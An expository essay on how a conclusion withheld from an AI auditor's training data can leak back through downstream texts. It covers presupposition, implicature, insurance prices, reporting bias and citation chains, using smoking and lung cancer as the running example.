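# How a conclusion withheld from an AI's training data can leak through texts that presuppose or build on it

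## Why a conclusion would be kept out of an AI auditor's training data

A language model learns to produce text by processing a very large amount of writing, most of it by people. Developers can withhold a conclusion from the model by removing the texts that state it before training. They then ask the trained model whether the conclusion is true, as an independent check. Most people who accept a claim learned it from other people, and a model that learned the claim from their writing adds little by agreeing. Its agreement would be worth more if it had never encountered the claim and still arrived at it from the evidence.

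An AI in this role is an *auditor*, and the claim it judges is the *withheld conclusion*. For example, engineers could delete every document that asserts that smoking causes lung cancer and train an auditor on the rest. But the rest would include insurance questionnaires, medical studies that adjust their figures for smoking, and texts about cigarette taxes, and much of this writing exists because people accept the claim. *Leakage* is the information about the conclusion, or about people's acceptance of it, that reaches the auditor through the remaining texts.

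### Errors that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, which makes a second model's opinion a less reliable check and gives people a reason to alter an auditor's training data instead. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. On the second leaderboard, where every question had three wrong options, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the first, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

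Models from the same company shared more errors. More surprisingly, accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even across companies and designs. A model from Google and one from a firm named Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Many of those models are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each model had to judge which of two responses was better, and each was right on 91–93% of 400 test pairs. Yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula turns this into a number of "effective" judges:

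n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the three judges carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. (The number summarises lost information. It does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.)

Adding more models does not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5%.

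Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree with each other wherever the key is wrong. That might explain part of the link between accuracy and shared error, but it seems unlikely to explain a 60% agreement rate among 71 models of very mixed quality.

A bigger problem with using these results to support withholding is that they show only that models share one another's errors, while an auditor of human beliefs is in trouble only if it shares *people's* errors. Kohli's figures even point away from this. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so the shared errors were cases in which the models agreed with each other and disagreed with most of the annotators.

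The most direct evidence comes from *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025), which compared the wrong answers of Llama and Qwen models with those of real students on 3,202 school-type questions. When a model chose a wrong option, it chose the students' most common wrong option 49–59% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. The range fell to 39–44% when the researchers scored each answer's text separately, without showing the model the list of options. The overlap is therefore real but moderate, and its size depends on how the models are tested. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that models inherited the biases of human forecasters, but it relies on a correlation across only five categories of question (r = 0.87, p = 0.053), too few to be reliable.

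A model can come to share a human error in at least two ways. One is by reading the error, and this is the only one that withholding addresses. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid disease named bixonimania and described it in two preprints (papers posted without peer review) under a fictitious author's name. According to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, AI tools soon began to tell users about the disease, and one of them put its frequency at one in 90,000. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) lists Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT among the systems that repeated it. Their agreement traced back to one person's hoax. They may have absorbed the preprints in training or found them by web search, but in either case they had no real evidence of the disease, because it did not exist.

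The other way is that the same problem misleads both people and models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in a short everyday problem caused errors in both people and 46 models. Both could work out when soup gets warmer, but did badly on the version where soup on the table gets colder. That mistake did not come from texts about soup, so deleting those texts would not fix it.

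For beliefs that rest on a research literature, the first way is probably the larger worry. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an AI trained on scientific papers may reproduce their consensus even where it is wrong, and recommends different training corpora as one of several remedies. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) says that when one AI checks another of the same design, the result is an echo, and that the ultimate check is contact with nature. That is fair, but this check can be slow. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, and nobody wants to repeat the smoking studies from the start just to check the original interpretation of the data.

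### Training, filtering and the auditor's task

Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, they feed it an enormous collection of text, the *corpus*, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment (a *token*). Nobody marks the sentences as true or false. Training favors whatever improves the predictions, which can include what the writers took for granted. *Finetuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as sample conversations that teach the model to answer questions.

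*Filtering* happens before training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that knew little about the parts of biology useful for weapons, so they removed the relevant documents from the training data and pretrained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. First, another model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then flagged every document in the corpus that contained two or more of those terms and kept the rest, about 92% of the pretraining documents. The strict version of the filter dropped every flagged document. In a milder version, used for the last stretch of training, a small classifier scored the flagged documents and dropped only those above a threshold. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

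So filtering is practical, but O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that was ignorant of a whole subject, and an auditor has to know the subject well. It needs the hospital records, the death rates and the animal experiments, and must lack only the conclusion that people drew from them. Evidence and conclusion tend to share vocabulary and often appear in the same document, so separating them requires much more precise filtering.

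*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a similar method that removes knowledge from a finished model instead of withholding it during training. The experimenter makes the model forget a mathematical theorem, along with its paraphrases and the lemmas that lead to it, then asks for a new proof. A proof-checking program determines whether the model succeeded. No such program can check claims about smoking, so the worth of the auditor's verdict depends much more on how the auditor reached it.

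Someone asks an AI auditor whether smoking causes lung cancer, and it gives a verdict with reasons, and perhaps a probability. The evidence can come from the training corpus or from documents placed in the question. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use information supplied in the question, so an experimenter can provide the evidence there. But carelessly chosen documents would also reveal the conclusion.

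### The argument for withholding

Why should anyone trust an auditor's endorsement more because of the filter? The reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The filter removes the texts that state the conclusion.
2. The remaining texts reveal little about whether people accept it.
3. Training does not assemble the little that they reveal.
4. So if the auditor endorses the conclusion, the endorsement reflects its own reading of the evidence.

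An endorsement like the one in step 4 is an *independent derivation*. An endorsement is an *inherited verdict* if the auditor endorses the conclusion because it learned from its training texts that people do.

Even if all three premises are granted, step 4 is a weaker claim than it may seem. The soup problems suggest that an auditor can read the evidence for itself and still misread it in the same way people did. Withholding the conclusion protects against copied mistakes, but it doesn't change the habits of reasoning that the auditor shares with people.

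The argument also doesn't show what to infer if an auditor fails to endorse the conclusion. The conclusion may be wrong, or the auditor may not have been capable enough to reach it. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small models on arithmetic without the number zero and tested whether they could discover it. The models failed, but that is no reason to doubt zero. They were about the size of GPT-2, a system from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about what a large modern auditor could do. Tens or hundreds of examples of zero were enough to improve the models substantially, and models that had already learned from ordinary language needed about half as many. This bears on leakage because, at least in that setting, a small amount of the missing material had a large effect.

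### Five texts about smoking

Premise 1 depends on the quality of the filter, which better engineering can improve. Premises 2 and 3 concern the texts that even a perfect filter for explicit statements would leave in place. The made-up examples below illustrate those texts. A *downstream text* is one that relies on the conclusion without arguing for it.

| Text | Kind | Relation to "smoking causes lung cancer" |
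|---|---|---|
| "Of 100 patients with lung cancer, 95 smoked. Of 100 patients with other illnesses, 75 did." | Evidence | Supports the claim, though a reader could accept the figures and suspect some other cause |
| "Mice developed tumours where we painted their skin with tobacco tar." | Evidence | Supports the claim indirectly, through another species and another organ |
| "Smoking causes lung cancer." | Explicit statement | Asserts it |
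| "The minister raised the cigarette tax to reduce deaths from lung cancer." | Downstream text | Applies it to policy |
| "She had never smoked, so her doctors looked for another cause of her lung cancer." | Downstream text | Takes it for granted, through the word "another" |

A crude filter that dropped every document mentioning both smoking (or cigarettes) and lung cancer would remove four of the five, including the hospital figures, which the auditor needs most. A precise filter would remove only the third. Real documents are also harder to filter than single sentences. The doctors who collected the hospital figures probably ended their paper with their conclusion, so the engineer would have to choose between losing the data and editing the paper.

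If the precise filter works perfectly, the sentences about the minister and the doctors stay in the corpus, and they cast doubt on premise 2. These sentences show that a government and a group of doctors act as if the claim were true, but contain no data on smoking and cancer.

One such sentence reveals very little, since ministers make mistakes and a tax raises money whatever it does for health. But a large corpus would contain thousands of them, from different countries and professions, all suggesting the same conclusion, and together they can reveal much more. A defender of withholding who argues that each sentence reveals little therefore also needs premise 3, that training does not combine these scattered hints.

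There is already reason to doubt premise 3. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that a model finetuned only on distances between known cities and an unnamed one could afterwards identify the unnamed city as Paris, although no single training text gave it away. The paper also found this ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and on more complex structures, so premise 3 is not simply false. How far it holds for a given auditor has to be measured.

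If premises 2 and 3 both fail, step 4 no longer follows. The auditor may still have reached its verdict by weighing the hospital figures and the evidence from mice, or it may have picked up what ministers and doctors believe. It would answer "yes" in either case. A fluent list of reasons would not show which happened, because a model that has picked up a verdict from others can still cite the evidence for it.

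## How a text conveys a conclusion it does not state

Suppose engineers have deleted every sentence asserting that smoking causes lung cancer. The remaining texts can still convey the claim to the auditor in at least four ways. Three have established names in linguistics and philosophy: *entailment*, *presupposition* and *conversational implicature*. The fourth, *practical reliance*, covers laws, prices and routines that people set up because they accept the claim.

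### Four relations between a text and a claim

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease" entails that smoking causes lung cancer, and a competent filter would catch that sentence. Entailments spread over several documents are harder to catch. One web page might state that every substance on an agency's list causes lung cancer, and another might contain the list, with tobacco smoke on it. Neither page states that smoking causes lung cancer, but together they entail it.

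A presupposition is something the writer treats as already accepted. In "Doctors were slow to realise that smoking causes lung cancer", the writer asserts that doctors were slow and presupposes that smoking causes lung cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many expressions that signal presuppositions, including verbs such as "know", "stop" and "continue", clauses that begin with "before" or "after", and descriptions that begin with "the".

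A conversational implicature is something a writer suggests without being committed to it. A writer who follows "He smoked forty a day" with "He died of lung cancer at fifty" suggests that smoking caused the cancer, because readers assume the writer put the two sentences together for a reason. The writer can take the suggestion back by adding "though his doctors blamed the asbestos he worked with". Presuppositions are harder to take back. "Doctors were slow to realise that smoking causes lung cancer, but it doesn't" sounds like a contradiction.

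A rule, price or routine practically relies on a claim if it would have little point were the claim false. For example, a hospital might ask every patient with a lung tumour how much they have smoked because the people who wrote the questionnaire believed that smoking causes lung cancer. Readers can infer the claim by considering why the hospital would ask.

Linguists detect presuppositions by negating a sentence or turning it into a question and checking what still follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", from which a reader can conclude that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal. In "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?", it no longer follows that the knave did anything illegal, but the writer still takes for granted that somebody stole the tarts.

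| Sentence | Negated | As a question | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease." (entailment) | "Smoking does not cause both lung cancer and heart disease." | "Does smoking cause lung cancer and heart disease?" | No |
| "Doctors were slow to realise that smoking causes lung cancer." (presupposition) | "Doctors were not slow to realise that smoking causes lung cancer." | "Were doctors slow to realise that smoking causes lung cancer?" | Yes |
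| "Tobacco has stopped being the town's main cause of lung cancer." (presupposition) | "Tobacco has not stopped being the town's main cause of lung cancer." | "Has tobacco stopped being the town's main cause of lung cancer?" | Yes, at least for the past |
| "He smoked forty a day and died of lung cancer." (implicature) | "It isn't true that he smoked forty a day and died of lung cancer." | "Did he smoke forty a day and die of lung cancer?" | No |
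| "The hospital asks patients with lung tumours whether they smoke." (practical reliance) | "The hospital does not ask them." | "Does the hospital ask them?" | The wording never committed the writer to it |

The tests sometimes fail. "We do not know that smoking causes lung cancer" contains the verb "know", but a cigarette company's spokesman could say it without accepting that smoking causes lung cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real case from 2008, in which General Dan McNeill told Reuters that he didn't know that Mullah Omar was alive, and didn't know if he was dead either. A reader wouldn't conclude from this that Omar was alive. Searching for a list of verbs is therefore not enough to find presuppositions automatically.

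### Common ground and accommodation

Readers often come to believe what a writer only took for granted. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) describes how this happens in conversation. The *common ground* is what everyone in the conversation accepts for its purposes, believes that everyone accepts, believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts, and so on. To presuppose something is to treat it as part of the common ground.

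In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister. But he notices that Alice takes it for granted, assumes that she would know, and has no reason to think she is being dishonest. So he comes to believe that she has a sister, and this becomes common ground between them. Stalnaker adds that this happens even if Bob rejects what Alice said, for example by answering that her sister can take a bus.

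Arguments about policy can work the same way. Two politicians who disagree about whether a cigarette tax has reduced the number of lung cancers caused by smoking both assume that smoking causes lung cancer. A reader who sides with neither still learns this from their argument.

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, had named this adjustment *accommodation* and stated a rule for it. If someone says something that requires a presupposition that isn't yet in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and provided nobody objects. This makes it surprisingly hard to say something that is unacceptable because a presupposition is missing. It also explains why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd, since the first half has already created the presupposition that the second half asserts.

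In *What is Presupposition Accommodation?*, von Fintel (2000) argues that hearers accept a presupposition that is new to them if they have no view on the matter and trust the speaker to know, or if they don't care enough to interrupt. Neither condition holds when the presupposed news is big. In his example, a daughter tells her father that she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle in a week. The father didn't know she was engaged, and he is unlikely to accept this without comment.

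Hearers also fail to accommodate when they can't tell what to add. In von Fintel's example, someone says out of the blue that John is having dinner in New York, too. The hearer can guess that someone else is dining there but has no idea who the speaker means. A filter that deletes single sentences can produce the same effect. If it deletes the first sentence of "Smoking causes lung cancer. Radon causes lung cancer too", the auditor can tell that the writer had another cause in mind, but not which one. If the next paragraph is about cigarettes, the auditor can easily guess that the missing cause is smoking.

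Readers of a printed text can't interrupt to question a presupposition, but they still accommodate it. Abrusán (2020), in *Presuppositions*, invites her readers to rewrite the first sentence of *Wuthering Heights*, in which the narrator has just returned from visiting his landlord, without any presuppositions. Readers of the novel haven't heard of the landlord before, but they accept that he exists. Institutions also use presuppositions to announce things. Von Fintel discusses a notice that the linguist Lauri Karttunen found in an official bulletin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: "We regret that children cannot accompany their parents to commencement exercises." The notice only asserts regret, but parents learned from it that they couldn't bring their children.

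### What accommodation could mean for a language model

Training adjusts a language model's parameters so that it predicts better. During training, the model has no conversation partner to ask whether it accepts a presupposition.

In training, a model might have to predict the word that follows "She developed lung cancer although she had never". A model that has learned the link between smoking and lung cancer can put most of its probability on "smoked", while one that hasn't must spread it over "married", "travelled", "complained" and thousands of other words. Training therefore rewards learning the link, and the resulting change in the model's weights is the closest thing to accommodation.

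Bob accommodates because he trusts Alice to know about her own family, whereas training has no separate step at which the model decides whether to trust the writer. The model may learn that some kinds of writer are unreliable, but only from other texts in its training data. People also tend to balk at a surprising presupposition, as the father does, while in training a surprising word generally produces a larger adjustment than an expected one. So a presupposition that a person would question may, at the first encounter, change the model more than an unsurprising one.

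It's also unclear how much the model has to learn to predict well. It could learn only that "smoked" tends to follow "lung cancer although she had never". Or it could learn that writers treat smoking as the usual cause of lung cancer, which would also help it predict questionnaires, obituaries and tax debates. The second is more useful across a large corpus, which is a reason to expect models to learn it to some extent. Researchers have run experiments on whether models finetuned on documents that assume a claim come to assert it themselves.

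This teaches the model, in the first place, what writers accept, because it has to learn that to predict what they write. What they accept may not be true. Stalnaker separates acceptance from belief, since people accept things for the sake of argument or to keep a calculation simple, and the common ground can include propositions that everyone present knows to be false. A model trained on fantasy novels learns that fantasy writers take dragons for granted, but it can still answer that dragons don't exist, because plenty of other texts classify them as imaginary. In the filtered corpus, few if any texts would mark the smoking claim as a fiction, so the model would have much less basis for distinguishing what writers take for granted from what is true.

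There is little direct evidence on how well models identify presuppositions. In *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 benchmark on which language models did worse than people at tasks that included presupposition and implicature. They also cite older work in which models often recovered presuppositions, and suggest this is because the words that signal them are so common in training data. In their own experiments on social stereotypes, they tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. When the prompt explicitly asked for a presupposition, the models produced ones that human annotators confirmed were plausible.

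The 2024 result is probably out of date, and the newer one measures something a little different from leakage. Chen and colleagues asked models about text in the prompt. An auditor model would encounter the presuppositions during training, among billions of other sentences, without being asked to list them. It could learn from a presupposition that it would fail to identify if asked, or identify one on request without having formed a belief about smoking from it during training.

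### What a reader can recover from the smoking texts

A reader who had never heard that smoking causes lung cancer could try to infer the claim from a text that presupposes or builds on it. The reader would want to know the topic (which two things the text connects), the direction (whether smoking raises or lowers the risk), the strength (by how much) and the scope (for which people and diseases).

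"She developed lung cancer although she had never smoked" gives the topic and the direction. The word "although" signals that the writer expected otherwise, and so believes that people who never smoke get lung cancer less often. The negation test is awkward here, since "She didn't develop lung cancer although she had never smoked" is barely English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends trying several constructions for this reason, and the expectation survives in "If she developed lung cancer although she had never smoked, test her house for radon". The sentence reveals little about strength, except that never smoking isn't complete protection. It concerns one woman, but the scope of the expectation is evidently people in general.

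The rival explanation is that smoking merely goes along with lung cancer. "She developed lung cancer although her fingers had no yellow stains" would be just as sensible, even though stained fingers are a sign of smoking and don't cause cancer.

Suppose researchers studying cancer in miners write that they "adjusted for smoking status", meaning that they compared smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers so that a difference in smoking habits couldn't explain a difference in cancer. The phrase reveals only that smoking was a topic, because researchers would adjust for it whether they thought it raised or lowered the risk. Some also adjust for it out of habit, because reviewers ask for it, or as a proxy for income or drinking.

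The figures around the phrase can give away much more. Suppose that 80% of the miners smoke and 20% of a comparison group of clerks do. The miners get lung cancer 2.93 times as often as the clerks, but the difference vanishes once the researchers adjust for smoking. Let *k* be the number of times more often smokers get lung cancer than non-smokers. If smoking accounts for the whole difference, then

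(0.8*k* + 0.2) / (0.2*k* + 0.8) = 2.93

which gives *k* ≈ 10. A reader can thus extract a tenfold difference from a paper about mining that contains no sentence on what smoking does. This is information about cancer rates as well as about the researchers' beliefs, so an auditor that used it would be doing part of the job people want it to do. It would still have to show that the association was causal.

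An insurer's premium table can indicate roughly how much more often smokers die than non-smokers. If a 40-year-old non-smoker pays £10 a month for life insurance, a smoker of the same age pays £20, and £4 of each premium covers the insurer's running costs, the remaining £6 and £16 suggest that smokers die about 2.7 times as often. The table may allow a separate estimate for each age. It doesn't isolate lung cancer, because the insurer pays out for every kind of death, and lung cancer could account for many or few of them. It also doesn't show that smoking causes the extra deaths, because the same prices would be profitable if smokers died sooner only because they were poorer or drank more.

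Unlike the insurer's prices, a warning-label law presupposes that smoking is a *cause* of lung disease. The label itself might state the withheld conclusion word for word, in which case the filter would remove it, but the corpus would keep a report that "the law requires every cigarette packet to carry a photograph of a diseased lung". The report contains no number, and the disease could be emphysema as easily as cancer. But the warning is meant to get people to stop smoking, which makes sense only if stopping would help. The most obvious alternative explanation for the law is that the legislators were mistaken, though they may also have acted on a mere suspicion or copied the law from a neighbouring country.

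Casual remarks are the hardest to filter. "Can I have one of your cancer sticks?" contains neither "smoking" nor "lung cancer", yet the nickname suggests that cigarettes cause cancer. It does so even in a negative sentence, such as "He never touched a cancer stick in his life". Slang is poor evidence of what people currently accept, since it can stay in use after people drop the belief behind it, as "sunrise" has. But slang is common, and it appears in novels, song lyrics and forum posts that no one would think to check for medical claims.

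The insurer's prices could reflect a mere correlation, and the warning label could be a government's mistake. Both together are harder to explain away, particularly if the corpus also contains the miners' study.

### What writers leave out

This channel is limited because people tend not to mention what everyone already knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called the resulting gap between the world and its description in text *reporting bias* and measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile travelled.

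Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more, and partly to people's preference for interesting subjects. If they are right, how often a claim appears in a corpus is a bad guide to how common or how certain the thing it describes is. For example, an auditor would struggle to learn the strength of the smoking effect by counting mentions of it.

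A system that merely counted how often texts mention a detail could even get the direction of a relationship wrong, because writers tend to mention a detail when it departs from what readers would assume. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of "an Egyptian-born Canadian", where nobody would bother to write "a Canadian-born Canadian". For the same reason, a journalist may be more likely to mention a lung cancer patient's smoking history when the patient never smoked. The system might then conclude that lung cancer is a disease of non-smokers. A more careful reader would avoid this mistake by noticing the word "although".

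Writers rely on facts they don't bother to state, and Schubert (2002), in *Can We Derive General World Knowledge from Texts?*, set out to collect them. In his example, the sentence "He entered the house through its open door" implies that houses have doors, that doors can be open, and that people can enter houses. His program worked on sentences whose grammatical structure people had already marked. It matched each phrase against a set of patterns, removed the inessential words, replaced individuals with types (so that "Mrs. MacReady" became "a woman"), and rephrased the result as a possibility. From a sentence saying that Blanche knew something must be causing Stanley's strange behaviour, it produced "Something may cause a behavior".

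Such results are weak. This method would turn "She developed lung cancer although she had never smoked" into something like "A woman may develop lung cancer" and "A woman may smoke", with no connection between them. Schubert admitted that his program didn't distinguish a causal claim such as "An assassination may lead to war" from "A trail may lead to a lake".

Gordon and Van Durme describe a later method that goes further by looking for disappointed expectations. From "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt", it derives the rule that a person who crashes her car may be hurt. Applied to our sentence, it would give the rule that people who never smoke usually don't get lung cancer. These methods used hand-built patterns long before today's language models existed, so fairly crude techniques can extract the information.

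Reporting bias also hides less than the counts suggest. KNEXT, the system that grew out of Schubert's work, found more than 900,000 instances of the claim that a person may have eyes and only about 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen, but it still learned both. Gordon and Van Durme report an evaluation of 480 KNEXT claims in which human judges preferred those found at least twice to those found only once. Further repetition made little difference to quality. Language models learn differently and probably need more repetition than KNEXT did, so an obscure conclusion may leak less than these figures suggest.

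A claim can become harder to filter out as it gains acceptance, because people write it in a different form. While people are still arguing about whether smoking causes lung cancer, they write the claim out in full, and a filter can find it. Once nearly everyone accepts it, they have less reason to assert it, and more of its traces are in words like "although" and "too". But people go on reporting things they care about even when the news is no surprise, as Gordon and Van Durme note. Health warnings surely qualify, so a filter would still find many explicit statements about smoking to delete. A settled point of chemistry or accounting, which nobody feels the need to warn anyone about, might appear almost entirely as a presupposition.

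## What citations and later research reveal about an earlier finding

Scientists cite the works they rely on, so researchers can measure how much of a finding remains in the papers that build on it. Suppose engineers delete the paper in which doctors first reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Later papers still cite it, often with a sentence summarizing the finding. A filter would catch the most explicit of these sentences but would probably miss others, such as "We extended the doctors' result to pipe smokers".

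### Rebuilding a paper from the sentences that cite it

Researchers who build automatic summarisers wanted to know whether the sentences that cite a paper could replace its abstract. *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020) reviews their work, including an early test by Aaron Elkiss and colleagues. Elkiss's team collected the sentences that cited each of 2,497 biomedical articles and scored how many words they shared with the article's abstract, giving rare words more weight. Scores ranged from 0, for two sentences with no words in common, to 1, for two with exactly the same words.

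| Texts compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sentences citing the same article, with each other | 0.132 |
| Sentences of one abstract, with each other | 0.118 |
| An abstract and the sentences citing its article | 0.082 |
| An abstract and the sentences citing a random other article | 0.009 |

An abstract was thus about nine times as similar to its own citing sentences as to those of a random article. The citing sentences also resembled each other slightly more than the sentences of an abstract did, which suggests that authors tend to cite an article for a few notable points. (In a small sample of 66 computing papers, the abstracts were the more uniform.)

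The scores show that citing sentences are about the right subject, but not that they report the result correctly. "Smoking causes lung cancer" and "Smoking does not cause lung cancer" would score as near-duplicates. The method also misses agreement between authors who use different words, as often happens in biology, where one protein can have several names.

According to the same review, a later test found that summaries built from abstracts were significantly better than those built from citing sentences, though each contained information the other lacked. *Generating Extractive Summaries of Scientific Paradigms* (2014) describes C-LexRank, a system based on the idea that a paper's contribution is probably important if several authors describe it. *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis* (2025), by Arnaout, Sternlicht and colleagues, proposes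 using citations to summarise how a paper's influence developed over time.

A removed paper's main conclusion is probably the easiest part to recover, because later authors repeat it. The details of the method and the authors' reservations are harder to recover. This is the opposite of what an auditor needs, since it should have the method and the figures but not the conclusion.

Famous findings are also much more exposed to leakage through citations than obscure ones. In Elkiss and colleagues' sample, most articles had only a few citing sentences, while a small number had dozens.

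### How a claim becomes more certain

The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a hormone laboratory in the 1970s and sorted the statements in scientific papers into five types. The examples below are made up.

| Type | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculates | "Perhaps cigarettes have something to do with the rise in lung cancer." |
| 2 | Makes a claim and comments on the state of the evidence | "There is some evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but the samples are small." |
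| 3 | Reports the claim with a source or a qualification | "Two hospital studies reported that smoking causes lung cancer." |
| 4 | States it plainly | "Smoking causes lung cancer." |
| 5 | Relies on it without stating it | "We compared only patients with the same smoking history." |

Latour and Woolgar called added phrases such as "there is some evidence that" *modalities*. Dropping the modality from a type 3 statement turns it into a type 4 statement. They warned that wording is an imperfect guide to how firmly scientists believe something. A reference can strengthen a claim by showing that somebody established it, or weaken it by reminding the reader that it had to be established.

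One paper reported that a synthetic hormone reduced the release of growth hormone in rats. Between 1974 and 1977 it received 62 citations from 53 papers. Thirty-one of these stated its conclusion as fact in an introduction. Four papers confirmed it with new data, and only one raised doubts, about a measurement. Most of the growth in support for the claim therefore came from researchers who used it without retesting it.

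A filter for explicit statements removes types 2, 3 and 4, because they all contain the words of the claim. But writers express their doubts in types 2 and 3. The filter leaves type 5, written by people who no longer had any doubts, so the claim may look more certain to the auditor than to someone reading the unfiltered literature.

Authors also lose qualifications when they summarise each other. In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) matched 13 million citing sentences with the most similar finding in the cited paper. A model scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims), and most pairs scored around 3.5. Scores were lower when the cited paper was older or from another field. They were also lower when the citing paper cited an intermediate paper alongside the original, particularly if the intermediate paper had described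 the original poorly. Chen and colleagues call this the "telephone effect".

A low score doesn't always mean that the authors exaggerated, because shortening or rewording a claim can also lower the score. A clearer example from the same study is a short 1980 letter about opioid use among hospital inpatients. By 2017 more than 600 publications had cited it, and fewer than 20% of them acknowledged the hospital setting. Many authors used it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general.

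Chen and colleagues also cite a check of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals, about 19% of which left out a crucial nuance or misrepresented the earlier research. *MyCites* mentions a stricter count in ecology, where 7.2% of 306 citations gave no support at all to the claim they accompanied. Such errors could build up. If each author in a chain of five relied only on the previous one and had a 19% chance of distorting the claim, it would come through intact about 35% of the time (0.81⁵). This is pessimistic, because many authors do read the original.

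AI-written text may add to the problem. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to fill the gaps. The human authors had disagreed with the cited work, or contrasted it with their own, in 19% of cases, while the models did so in 11–17%. Where the human sentence was critical, the model's was supportive in 12–31% of cases, but the opposite change occurred in only 4–8%. The models saw only the neighbouring sentences and some basic details of the paper, so they were guessing whether the original was critical, not suppressing criticism they had read. Newer models have since replaced those tested. Still, if scientists let similar models draft their citations, later training data will contain fewer signs of disagreement.

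### A claim that gained more authority than its evidence supported

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced this process for the claim that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. He collected all 242 English-language papers in the medical index PubMed that addressed the claim, which were linked by 675 citations. Following the citations from paper to paper, he counted 220,553 paths that supported the claim.

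Only ten of these papers presented data on whether the protein is abnormally present in patients' muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer, out of the thousands in a typical biopsy section.

Greenberg sorted what went wrong into three kinds of distortion:

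- *Citation bias.* The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six critical ones received 6%. The supportive laboratory had itself written two of the critical papers, and its members almost never cited them.
- *Amplification.* Authors cited reviews and other papers that contained no data on the claim. Four reviews from one research group lay on 95% of all the paths.
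- *Invention.* Some authors turned hypotheses into facts merely by citing them. One paper stated that the protein appears before other damage, and cited a paper whose authors had written only that it "may represent early changes". Others cited papers that didn't discuss the timing at all, or described critical results as confirmation.

Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical citations reached only 21, even though nobody had refuted the critical data. Greenberg ranked the papers by authority, using a method similar to the one search engines use for web pages, and the top ten all endorsed the claim. When he simulated a literature whose authors had also acknowledged the critical results, five of the six critical papers became authorities.

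Greenberg studied why people believed the claim and did no experiments on whether it was true. He examined only one claim, chosen partly because he thought it important to patients. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in 51 studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, where an article questioning the operation received only two citations.

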